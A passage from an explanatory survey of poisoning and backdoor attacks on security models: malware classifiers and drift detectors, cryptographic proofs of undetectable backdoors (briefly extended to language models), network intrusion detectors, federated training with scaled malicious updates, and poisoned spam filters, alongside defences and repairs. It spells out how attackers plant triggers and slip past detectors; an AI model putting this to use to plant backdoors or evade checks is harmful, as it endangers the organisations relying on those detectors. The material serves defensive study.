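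The attack success rate fell from 98% to 93% for Mobisec, from 93% to 79% for Leadbolt and from 95% to 92% for Tencentprotect. The researchers say the side effects also made the attack slightly less stealthy, but this hardly shows in MNTD's results. Its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.52 for the three families, no higher than before. Giving MNTD the exact list of 2,171 features the attacker could use did not help, which suggests that training on the wrong features was not the only reason it had failed earlier. The researchers did not repeat the other three tests on these triggers because MNTD had been the strongest defence.

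They suggest that defenders could search for a backdoor in one malware family at a time. An attacker could respond by dividing a family into smaller groups with different triggers. Defenders could also remove features that mainly distinguish one family from another, since the attack was least selective for families that resembled other malware. That might make selective backdoors harder to build but, judging by the result for Cussul, not necessarily easier to detect.

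### Drift detectors as a second barrier

A defender who cannot find the backdoor may still be able to stop the malware that uses it. Some malware classifiers are paired with a drift detector, which copes with concept drift by sending files unlike the training data to human analysts. A poisoner then has to get malware past both the classifier and the detector.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested this arrangement on Windows and Android malware. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and added a trigger to harmless files. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malware harmless and the drift detector did not rank it among the most unusual files. In most tests, analysts examined the 500 files ranked most unusual, about 8% of the month's Windows files or 12% of its Android files.

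One of the two drift detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the features from that list. Training also pulls files of the same class together in the compressed space and pushes the classes apart. For a new file, CADE measures the distance to the centre of each class and compares it with how far that class's training files typically are from the same centre. A file that fits neither the harmless nor the malicious class goes to an analyst.

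Transcendent, the other detector, asks how well a file fits the class the model predicts. For each class $c$ it calculates $p_c$, the share of that class's training files that are at least as unusual as the new one. Its score for a file with predicted class $y$ is

$$p_y\,\big(1 - \max_{c \ne y} p_c\big)$$

and the files with the lowest scores go to analysts. Suppose the model predicts "harmless", 60% of harmless training files are at least as unusual as the new file, and 10% of malicious ones are. The score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If only 5% of harmless files were as unusual, it would be 0.045. Transcendent judges how unusual a file is by its distance from the boundary between the classes, so a file far inside the harmless side looks typical. CADE may flag the same file because it is far from the harmless centre.

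More poison generally helped the attack or made little difference when the classifier was used alone. When the classifier was combined with CADE, more poison sometimes lowered the attack's overall success rate, and the same happened with Transcendent when it used CADE's kind of autoencoder. The researchers' explanation is that the autoencoder must keep the poisoned files distinguishable so that it can rebuild each one, but there is little room near the centre of the harmless files. As the number of poisoned files grows, the autoencoder learns to place files with the trigger further out. Malware with the trigger lands there too, and the drift detector flags it as unusual.

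In one Windows test, the autoencoder compressed each file to eight numbers, and the attacker had prepared the trigger on a similar autoencoder. As the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance between malware with the trigger and the centre of the harmless files rose from 1.15 to 2.33, and the attack success rate against the classifier alone rose from 87% to 91%.

Crowding did not occur in every test. The distance fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67, when the attacker prepared the trigger on a substitute classifier instead. It also fell in the Windows tests with a larger autoencoder, which used 128 numbers. The distance grew in most of the Android tests even with the larger autoencoder, but the Android data had far more features.

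The results support using defensive layers with different objectives. The classifier only has to separate harmless from malicious files, while the autoencoder also has to preserve what makes each file distinctive, so a trigger that gets past one may not get past the other. In a related test, where the attacker changed malware without poisoning the training data, Transcendent was much easier to evade when it used a network like the classifier's than when it used an autoencoder. This suggests that a second layer adds less if it represents files the same way as the first.

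However, the experiment favoured the defender in some respects. The analysts never made mistakes, and the attacker designed each trigger against either a substitute classifier or a substitute autoencoder, never both. A trigger designed against both might do better. The experiment also favoured the attacker, because every file added at retraining was poisoned, whereas a real vendor would also add new clean files.

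### What the undetectability theorem proves

Better detectors may find backdoors that current ones miss, but some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer and keeps a secret key. The key lets the company reverse the model's verdict on any input by changing that input slightly.

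"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let $h$ be a model from honest training, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $D$ any test that runs in a reasonable time and answers 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[D(h)=1]\big|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks towards zero faster than one divided by any fixed power of the problem's size. The test then raises the alarm almost equally often for both kinds of model. In the terms used for MNTD, its AUC would be practically 0.5.

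The researchers proved two main versions of the result, which differ in what the customer can see. In the black-box version, the customer can only give the model inputs and read its answers. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature activates the backdoor, and finding such an input without the key amounts to forging a signature. This construction works for any classifier and requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, a customer who can read the model's code might notice the signature check.

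The white-box version is undetectable even to someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of a simple network consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the layer after it. The company replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every value the first layer produces, which reverses the verdict. Telling these numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. The proof of undetectability depends on those problems being hard.

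The company trains on clean data and follows the prescribed algorithm, except that it cheats in choosing the random numbers. Someone who uploads files to a malware collection has no control over these numbers, so the theorem does not show that such a person could plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think that poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral methods can find traces of it. That argument is weaker for malware than for images, since spectral signatures found little of the Combined poison, although this does not prove that every other method would fail too.

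The white-box theorem also covers few of the models in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose parameters come from a known random distribution, a description that does not fit a pre-trained model. Later researchers extended white-box backdoors to other networks and to language models, mainly by using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique is still impractical, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a heavy piece of cryptography.

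Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if an attacker installs a secret rule for what counts as a trigger only through the labels of poisoned samples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn the rule too. The training procedure that installed the rule learned it from examples, so the defender can run the same procedure. In tests on four language models, attackers installed a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a much more complex rule, both did no better than chance.

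This proof gives limited reassurance about malware classifiers. It does not directly apply to clean-label poisoning, because the attacker's information enters through the choice and alteration of files rather than through false labels. The defender also needs representative examples of inputs with and without the trigger, and may get these only after an attack.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

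A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach resembles a way of correcting a faulty calculator. Suppose a program adds whole numbers modulo $n$ (starting again from 0 after $n-1$) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. Each calculation has an effectively random input, so the chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gives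 the wrong answer when asked for $x+y$ directly.

A backdoored classifier also gives good answers on most inputs and bad ones on a few that the attacker chooses. The same method works if the correct answers follow a pattern regular enough for the defender to calculate the answer for one input from the classifier's answers on random inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove this for answers close to a linear or polynomial function, and have a related method for some functions of yes-or-no features, including shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a rule this simple for whether a program is malicious, so the proofs do not provide a defence for malware classifiers.

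*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) offers a practical repair without such a proof. The defender needs a small set of clean files but doesn't need to know the trigger. PBP trains a new network on these files while forcing its internal activity to resemble that of the suspicious network. The parameters that change most during this training are the most likely to carry the backdoor. PBP then adds random noise to the suspicious network and retrains it on the clean files. In alternate rounds, it pushes the parameters it identified in the opposite direction from normal training.

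In tests with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%, PBP reduced the success rate of the Combined attack on Windows malware from about 99% to 15–18%. Ordinary retraining on the same clean files left the success rate above 99%. Against Jigsaw Puzzle on Android apps, PBP reduced the rate from 83–100% to 1–13%. However, clean accuracy on the Windows data fell from about 99% to 96.5%, so the repaired network made more than three times as many mistakes on ordinary files. A vendor would probably not release such a model if it could retrain on better data. PBP is more useful to a customer who has bought a model and cannot retrain it from scratch, provided the model is a neural network rather than a set of decision trees.

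A dishonest supplier could also prepare for this kind of repair. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone who builds a neural network can rewrite it so that ordinary retraining by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. PBP's added noise might disturb such a network, but the proof does not cover that case. A poisoner who only contributes files cannot rewrite the network, so repair is more promising against poisoned data than against a supplier who controls the training.

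## Poisoned network intrusion detectors, trained alone or jointly

Malware classifiers can only catch attackers who use a malicious file. Someone who guesses a password or floods a server with requests may not need one, but still leaves traces in network traffic that network intrusion detectors look for. Researchers have poisoned such detectors in the laboratory, using public datasets and models they trained themselves. None of the detectors described here ran in a commercial cloud service.

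### Connections as rows of numbers

Many detectors work from flow records, which summarise connections without storing their contents. AWS's *Flow log records* documents the format for Amazon's cloud customers. A record gives the two machines' addresses, the port numbers (which usually indicate the service in use), the number of packets and bytes, and the start and end times. One example is a remote login session with 54 packets and 8,855 bytes in 112 seconds. By default a record covers at most ten minutes, so a longer connection produces several.

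Researchers usually calculate more properties from the packets themselves, such as their average size or the total time between successive packets in each direction. A flow then becomes a row $x$ of about 80 numbers. A neural network passes this row through several layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and replaces negative results with zero. For the first layer,

$$h = \max(0,\; Wx + b)$$

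where $W$ holds the weights and $b$ a constant for each neuron. The last layer gives each class $c$, such as "benign" or "botnet", a score $z_c$, which the network converts into a probability:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the only classes are benign and botnet, with scores of 3 and 1, the network assigns the flow an 88% probability of being benign. In a backdoored network, the trigger raises the benign score enough to outweigh everything else in the flow.

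### An imitation office in Amazon's cloud

Several of the experiments use the same dataset, described in the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*. In February and March 2018 the institute and Canada's Communications Security Establishment, an intelligence agency, built an imitation company on Amazon's cloud, with five departments, 420 machines and 30 servers. Software generated the harmless traffic from statistical profiles of real users, and 50 other machines carried out the attacks. The dataset contains about 16.2 million flows, roughly 17% of them attacks.

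The data comes from a cloud, but it records an ordinary office network of mostly Windows computers exchanging web pages, email and files. A company that runs databases and short-lived programs in the cloud would have different traffic. AWS's own flow records also contain no times between packets, so a detector using only those records would lack some of this dataset's features. FKIE-CAD's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018*, an entry in a German research institute's catalogue of datasets, lists a 2022 study of errors in this dataset and its predecessor.

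The institute labeled each flow using its own attack schedule and the flow's addresses, so an outsider could not have changed the labels by sending traffic. Poisoning experiments on this dataset therefore assume an attacker who can alter the finished records, for example by publishing a modified copy.

### A backdoor from about 130 flows

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, trained a network with five hidden layers on 80% of this data. They altered one feature in a tiny share of the training flows so that the network would classify attacks as benign when they had the same alteration. The lowest poisoning rate they highlight is 0.001%, or about 130 of 13 million training flows if they used the whole dataset. The real number is probably a little smaller because they first removed invalid records.

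Triggers based on the time between packets worked almost every time at very low poisoning rates, averaged over four kinds of attack. Triggers based on packets per second needed much more poison. But when the researchers poisoned two rate features that were weak alone together, the attack success rate reached nearly 100% at the lowest poisoning rates, so removing the timing features from a detector would not make it safe.

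Accuracy on clean flows stayed at about 97% in the tests with two poisoned features, and the single-feature attacks caused no visible loss. Ordinary validation would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

The 0.001% figure is still close to a best case for the attacker. The table shows results for password-guessing attacks, with flow counts calculated for the whole dataset. The last column shows the attack success rate after a repair that removes suspicious neurons.

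| Poisoning rate | Poisoned flows (approx.) | Attack success rate | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 260 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 650 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 1,300 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 6,500 | 100% | 1% |

Nearly three quarters of these attacks would still have raised an alarm at the headline rate. But 650 flows is a very small number, since one machine can open that many connections in minutes.

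Producing the trigger in real traffic may be harder than the experiment suggests. The features of a flow depend on each other. For example, packets per second is the number of packets divided by the duration, so a sender who spreads the same packets over twice the time also halves the rate. A record in which only one of these features has changed could not come from a real connection, and a simple consistency check might expose it. An attacker also has only indirect control over the packets that the victim's server sends back, and one of the strongest triggers used the time between those packets.

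### Comparing a suspicious model with a reference

Spelter and colleagues also developed a way to find the poisoned feature in a finished model by changing one feature at a time. Neural Cleanse searches for a combination of features at once, which works badly for flows because their features differ so much in scale and meaning.

The procedure starts with flows that the model classifies as attacks. For each feature, it adds an amount to the value, overwrites it with a fixed value, or replaces it with a value from a real benign flow. It records the smallest change that makes the model classify at least a chosen share of the flows, such as 80%, as benign, and the largest share that the model classifies as benign under any of the three methods.

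Clean models are also sensitive to some features, so these measurements alone can mislead. When the poisoned feature was the rate of packets returning from the destination, it ranked only 21st by the smallest change needed. The top-ranked feature, which had not been poisoned, needed a change about an eighth as large.

The researchers therefore train a reference model of the same design on a small set of data that they trust, and repeat the search on it. For feature $i$, let $a_i$ be the difference between the two models in the smallest change needed, and $b_i$ the difference in the largest share of flows turned benign. Both are divided by the largest such difference for any feature, so they range from 0 to 1. The suspicion score is

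$$\text{Score}_i = \frac{a_i + b_i + \sqrt{a_i^2 + b_i^2}}{3}$$

When the researchers poisoned flow duration, that feature had the largest difference on the first measure, so $a_i = 1$. On the second measure, its difference was 88% of the largest. Its score was 1.07, and the next-highest feature scored 0.67.

Spelter and colleagues write that the poisoned feature consistently scored much higher than all others, but one of their results contradicts this. When they poisoned the total time between returning packets, it scored 0.889, second to the rate of returning packets (0.914), which they had not poisoned in that test. Both features describe the timing of the same packets, which may be why they are hard to tell apart. An analyst who checked the top few features would still have found the poisoned one, but software that automatically deleted flows based on the top feature would have deleted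 the wrong data.

The score also cannot show whether a model is poisoned at all. The feature with the largest difference on one measure gets a 1 on that measure, which makes its total score at least two thirds, even if the two models differ only because one learned from less data. To set an alarm threshold, a defender would need to know how scores vary between clean models.

The trusted data needs to be clean, because a reference model trained on poisoned flows might learn the same backdoor. This is less likely at very low poisoning rates. At 0.001%, a random sample of 10,000 flows has about a 90% chance of containing no poison, even if nobody checks it. At 1%, it would contain about 100 poisoned flows. A small sample may also include few examples of rare attacks, which would make the reference model behave differently for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

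A defender who knows the trigger can delete the matching flows and retrain, or remove the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger and then train the network briefly on clean data. The second repair, shown in the table above, nearly always worked, but at a poisoning rate of 0.005% a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Spelter and colleagues point out that this is the lowest rate at which the original backdoor worked every time, but they do not establish why the repair was less effective at that rate.

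### Following the trigger through the network

A defender without trusted data may be able to use the poisoned data itself to detect a backdoor. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) look for groups of flows that the neural network classifies as benign for unusual reasons.

Their method relies on the way each layer replaces negative results with zero. For any one flow, some neurons output zero and have no effect. What remains is a simple weighted sum of the features, apart from a constant:

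$$z(x) = \sum_j \beta_j(x)\, x_j$$

The weight $\beta_j(x)$ can differ from flow to flow because different flows activate different neurons. The product $\beta_j(x)\,x_j$ is feature $j$'s contribution to the network's output, so a feature with a weight of 2 and a value of 3 contributes 6. The researchers calculate these contributions for all flows that the network classifies as benign and group similar flows together. If a group differs from the largest one mainly in one feature's contribution, an analyst examines that feature.

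They tested this on simulated attacks against a small company, with a trigger in 1% of the flows. The trigger was an unusual value of "time to live", a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through. Senders can set this value freely, so the trigger is easier to produce in real traffic than a change in one timing statistic. Before the repair, the network caught only 5% of malicious flows that contained the trigger.

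The method put 3,233 of the 3,236 flows with the trigger into one group. To remove the backdoor, the researchers traced the active paths, the chains of weights that connect a feature to the output through active neurons. They then zeroed the weights leading from the suspicious feature into paths typical of that group, which required no retraining. Afterward, the network detected 91% of malicious flows with the trigger, about the same as for those without it.

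The repair worked almost as well against a two-feature trigger, but about 12% of the flows containing it ended up in the ordinary group. Triggers spread over more features might be harder to find.

Høyheim and colleagues' method needs no trusted clean data, but it needs enough flows with the trigger to form a group. In their tests, about 8% of the grouped flows had the trigger. At Spelter and colleagues' lowest poisoning rate, a training set of this size would contain about a dozen such flows. The grouping algorithm might treat so few as outliers, which the method ignores, and the repair considered only paths that a group had used more than 50 times. A reference model is therefore more promising when poison is scarce and some data can be trusted, while using active paths is more promising when poison is plentiful and there is no trusted data.

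The active-paths method also cannot distinguish a planted backdoor from an accidental shortcut. If all the attacks in a dataset came from machines with the same time-to-live value, a network trained on unpoisoned data might rely on that value too. An analyst would want to know about either, but only a backdoor would be a reason to look for an attacker.

### New traffic or new poison

Retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to add poisoned data. Defenders often select flows for retraining because they look different from earlier ones. Poisoned flows may also look different, so a system that collects examples of concept drift may collect them too.

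Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, tried to separate the two. They trained image classifiers to distinguish ordinary applications from botnets, using raw network traffic with each byte turned into a grey pixel. They applied the clean-label attacks that Severi and colleagues had designed for malware classifiers, adding triggers to 5% of the benign samples. Attack success rates ranged from 77% to 86%. These figures overstate the attack's success, because the researchers kept only the eight of twelve poisoned models in which it worked more than 75% of the time. Only one of the four models poisoned with the well-hidden Combined method passed that threshold.

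The researchers tested each new sample by replacing some of its most important bytes with bytes from random malicious traffic and measuring how much the model's malware score changed. Replacing enough bytes damages the trigger, so the score of a malicious sample that relies on it should change sharply. In one test, the score changed by about 225% for samples with the trigger, 150% for Gmail traffic, which the model had never seen, and 25% to 75% for familiar clean traffic. An earlier detector, not designed for drift, made errors on 32% of samples without drift and on 72% when the researchers added the Gmail traffic.

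This test helps against a backdoor already in the model, which is the case the researchers studied. It would probably miss the first poisoned samples to reach a clean model, because a trigger has no effect on the score until the model has learned it. To catch those samples before retraining, a vendor would need another check, such as a comparison with trusted data.

Detectors that update after every flow leave even less time for checks. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) flipped 40% of the labels in a stream of traffic from household devices, an availability attack rather than a backdoor, and one classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 19%. Two of the five classifiers stayed at 94%, but a model would get exactly the same scores by giving every flow the most common label, so these results don't show that the two resisted the attack. Attacks that gradually shift what a detector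 classifies as normal mainly threaten systems that learn from live activity.

### Joint training without shared traffic

In the examples so far, a single organisation trained each detector on data held in one place. Organisations that face similar attacks could learn from each other, but their traffic may reveal too much about their business to share. Federated training lets them build a joint detector while each keeps its own data. A server sends every participant the current model. Each participant trains it on local traffic and returns the changed parameters, and the server combines them into the next model.

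The standard way to combine them is federated averaging, from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). If $G^t$ is the model in round $t$, $U_k$ the version that participant $k$ returns, and $n_k$ the size of that participant's dataset, then

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big(U_k - G^t\big)$$

where $n$ is the total size of all the datasets.

The benefits of joint training can be large. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten industrial sites, each with a different mix of attacks. Detectors trained at a single site averaged 0.54 on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms and gives every class equal weight. The joint detector scored 0.71, nearly as high as one trained on all the sites' data pooled together. The gain was largest for attacks that a site had rarely seen.

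The server never receives the training data, however, so it cannot search for poisoned flows. It has to evaluate each participant by the parameters it sends back.

### Scaling up a malicious update

Averaging dilutes a malicious update. Suppose ten participants have equal amounts of data and one parameter is currently 0.50. Nine honest participants leave it there, but the tenth, an attacker, returns 0.90 because that value helps create a backdoor. The average is only 0.54.

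The attacker can compensate by multiplying the change. The wanted change is 0.40, so with ten participants the attacker needs a change of 4.00 and returns 4.50. The new average is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.50 + 4.50}{10} = 0.90$$

and the attacker has set the shared parameter alone. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced this attack, called model replacement. It works best late in training, when honest participants change the model very little. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that several attackers can also carry it out together. In the example, two attackers could each return 2.50, which is less conspicuous.

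The server can respond by clipping, which means shrinking any update larger than a set limit. If the limit in the example is a change of 0.40, the average goes back to 0.54. Clipping does not stop an attacker who sends small updates in every round, and this kind of attack succeeded in several experiments.

### Experiments with malicious participants

One way to avoid the problem is to have the models vote instead of averaging them. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), three participants each trained 100 decision trees, and the joint detector took a majority vote among all 300. When one participant flipped up to 60% of its labels, the accuracy of its own trees fell to 84%, but the joint detector stayed above 99.9% because the 200 trees from the honest participants outvoted them. The server could also identify the attacker by testing each participant's trees separately, although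 a backdoor would be harder to catch this way.

Averaged neural networks have done much worse. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, divided about a million flows from the imitation office among ten participants. The malicious ones added a trigger to their data so that the joint detector would classify attacks as benign. The researchers compared plain averaging with two defences in which the server has a small trusted dataset. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as one trained on the trusted data. RepGuard also compares how the models represent trusted flows internally, discards the participants with the lowest scores and mixes in the server's own update. The table shows average attack success rates with a moderately strong trigger:

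| Malicious participants out of ten | Plain averaging | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 67% | 49% |
| 2 | 94% | 98% | 68% |
| 3 | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 99% | 100% | 64% |

A single malicious participant was usually enough to plant a working backdoor, and RepGuard still let through half or more of the attacks. These figures are averages of six runs that varied a lot. In other tests with a trigger of the same strength and two attackers, the share of attacks that RepGuard let through was as low as 40%. The apparent improvement with four attackers may be chance, or it may result from RepGuard's rule of discarding two participants for every suspected attacker, which would leave only two of the ten participants.

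The strength of the trigger mattered more than the choice of defence. With a weak trigger, RepGuard reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 10%. With a strong one, the backdoor worked nearly every time regardless of the server's defence. On one of two other datasets, both defences lowered the strong trigger's success rate from 100% to just under 60%. The averaging step does not stop stronger triggers, but they change the traffic more and so should be easier to notice in use.

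Tusar and Sazid also show why earlier studies may have been too optimistic. When they gave RepGuard the attacker's exact trigger to test with, the attack success rate fell from 49% to 12%. They argue that many defenses' reported successes depended on this knowledge, which a real defender would not have.

Other ways of combining updates have had more success. In an industrial experiment, Aljumaily and colleagues made two of the ten sites malicious and tested a backdoor both with and without multiplying the attackers' update by three. With plain averaging, the unscaled backdoor worked every time. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* had found that averaging cancels most of an unscaled update and that the backdoor soon disappears from the joint model. The industrial experiment was more favourable to the attackers, because a fifth of the participants were malicious and took part in all 30 rounds.

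| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Update multiplied by three |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 5% | 6% |
| Multi-Krum | 40% | 0.4% |
| PVBRF-ID's filter | 100% | 87% |
| PVBRF-ID's filter with clipping | 99% | 5% |

The trimmed mean sorts the ten values of each parameter, drops the three highest and three lowest, and averages the remaining four. In the example above, it would drop the attacker's value and leave the parameter at 0.50. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that are most similar to each other. Its 40% is an average over runs in which the backdoor worked either every time or almost never. PVBRF-ID's filter accepts an update if it is not too large and its direction is close enough to that of the server's trusted update.

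Scaling helped the defender here because it made the malicious updates large enough for clipping and Multi-Krum to stop them, while unscaled backdoor updates were small and pointed in a normal direction. The trimmed mean worked against both, which is encouraging, but the trigger used the three least informative features. Honest sites probably had little reason to change the parameters linked to those features, so the attackers' values would have stood out. A trigger built from features that every site uses might survive trimming more often.

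### Honest participants who look suspicious

These defences all look for updates that differ from the others or from a trusted one. Honest updates differ as well, because participants have different traffic. Suppose the server's trusted update changes three parameters by (1, 1, 0). A site that sees mostly one type of attack returns (1, −0.2, 0), and an attacker who trains mainly on normal data and adds a small backdoor returns (1, 0.9, 0.3). FLTrust and PVBRF-ID compare directions using the cosine of the angle between two updates:

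$$\cos(u, r) = \frac{u \cdot r}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

The result is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The honest site scores 0.55 and the attacker 0.97, so a threshold strict enough to reject the attacker would also reject the honest site.

Aljumaily and colleagues measured how often defences reject honest sites by testing with no attackers present. Multi-Krum accepted 93.5% of updates from the most typical third of sites, but only 40.7% from the least typical third. A strict limit on the size of updates had a similar effect. The excluded sites are often the ones that have seen rare attacks, so the joint detector loses the knowledge that joint training was meant to share. With a looser limit, PVBRF-ID accepted more than 99% of updates from both groups, but it also accepted the backdoors.

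Greater differences between participants' data do not weaken every defence. In Tusar and Sazid's tests, RepGuard allowed 48% of attacks when the data differed most and 94% when it was nearly the same. The researchers think RepGuard benefits most from mixing in the server's own update when honest participants disagree. But the results did not change steadily between these extremes and varied widely from run to run.

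The server needs access to individual updates to compare them, but updates reveal something about the data behind them. Aljumaily and colleagues could estimate each site's mix of attacks from unprotected updates with a correlation of 0.81. In PVBRF-ID, each site therefore splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends them to separate servers, which can jointly test the update without either having all of it. This protects the sites' privacy only if the servers do not share what they receive.

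### One fault in every participant's detector

After joint training, every participant receives the same model, so a backdoor introduced through one company's data also works against companies whose own data was clean. Those companies cannot find the cause by searching their records, and testing the model on their own traffic would show the accuracy they expect.

Some participants may be more vulnerable than others, especially if they adapt the model to their own data. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) measured this on text and handwriting, not network traffic. With only 0.1% to 0.5% of participants malicious, the backdoor worked more than 60% of the time on average for the worst-affected quarter of honest participants. An average over all participants would understate the danger to that group. The backdoor spread less well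 when participants' data had little in common.

Poisoning is harder to remove when a detector is built by averaging than when it is built by voting. In Muallem and colleagues' system, the server could delete the attacker's 100 trees and keep the rest. In federated averaging, honest participants build on the poisoned model in every later round, so expelling the attacker does not remove the backdoor. The server would have to return to a model from before the attack and repeat the training without that participant. It would also have to warn anyone who had built another model from the joint detector, since that model may contain the backdoor too.

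## Detectors that keep learning from live activity

Some security models keep training on the activity they monitor, or on reports from the people they protect, so anyone who can use the service can contribute training data. Spam filters are the best-known example. Cloud services use the same approach to learn what is normal for an account, a server or a network.

### Teaching a spam filter the wrong words

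SpamBayes, an open-source filter, gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam), then combines the scores of the words in a message. Apart from a correction for rare words, the score is

$$q(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

where $s(w)$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word $w$ and $h(w)$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.05. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the word and the filter learns from them, the score rises to 0.51. The word no longer counts in a message's favour.

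In the 2008 attack on SpamBayes, every spam message contained a whole dictionary, so this happened to most of the vocabulary at once. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) puts this at 101 messages added to a training set of 10,000. The attacker didn't need to falsify any labels, because the messages really were spam.

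Nelson also tested a targeted version. The attacker guesses some of the words in an email the victim is expecting and sends spam containing them, so that the filter blocks the email when it arrives. In another version, the attacker's messages enter the training data as legitimate mail, and the filter later lets the attacker's spam through.

These were laboratory experiments, not attacks on a cloud mail service. Nelson also reproduces four real emails that resemble the attack messages. None advertises anything, and three contain many rare words. They may have been poisoning attempts, but a spammer's failed or test messages could look the same.

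One of the researchers' defences, Reject On Negative Impact, trains the filter with and without each new message and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse on known mail. This suits dictionary attacks, in which each message does measurable damage, but is less suited to targeted attacks, because the target email has not arrived yet and cannot be included in the test.

### False reports to Gmail

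Gmail learns partly from its users' clicks. *The War Against Spam*, an early description of the system by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explained that Google kept statistics on how much spam came from each sender. The counts came from automatic classification and from users who clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". A phishing campaign could change its source and content by the hour, so the filter had to adapt quickly to a few examples.

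The three Google engineers also noted that many users rarely or never reported anything, and few checked their spam folders for legitimate mail. This probably makes false "Not Spam" reports more effective, because there are few honest ones to outweigh them.

Spammers have tried to exploit this. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported "massive amounts" of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts to skew its spam classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is good first-hand evidence that attackers tried to poison a live cloud service.

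Bursztein's account is not evidence that the campaigns succeeded. It gives no error rates for the filter before and after them, and does not explain how Google told coordinated reports from honest mistakes. It also does not give the number of emails, which Vassilev and colleagues later put in the millions.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. Bursztein also recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and testing it before release on a fixed collection of known attacks and ordinary content. Comparing versions could miss a slow attack, since each update would differ only slightly from the last. The fixed collection is better at revealing accumulated damage, but only for the kinds of mail engineers chose to include.

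### How a baseline absorbs an intruder

The same post describes an anomaly detector for Google's cloud. When the price of bitcoin rose in 2017, criminals used stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency on Google's machines. The detector detected the mining because a machine's resource use changed sharply when mining began. A machine that had mined from its first day would show no such change, so the detector would have to compare it with other machines.

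Account monitors have the same problem. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework, developed at the bank Wells Fargo, for monitoring logons to cloud software. For each user, the framework records the applications, internet addresses, devices and request types seen over the past 14 days, and the share of logons that succeeded. It recalculates this baseline regularly, for example daily, and gives a high anomaly score to new activity that departs from it.

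One part of the score measures how rare a value $v$, such as an internet address, is for user $u$:

$$-\ln \frac{n_u(v) + 1}{N_u + K}$$

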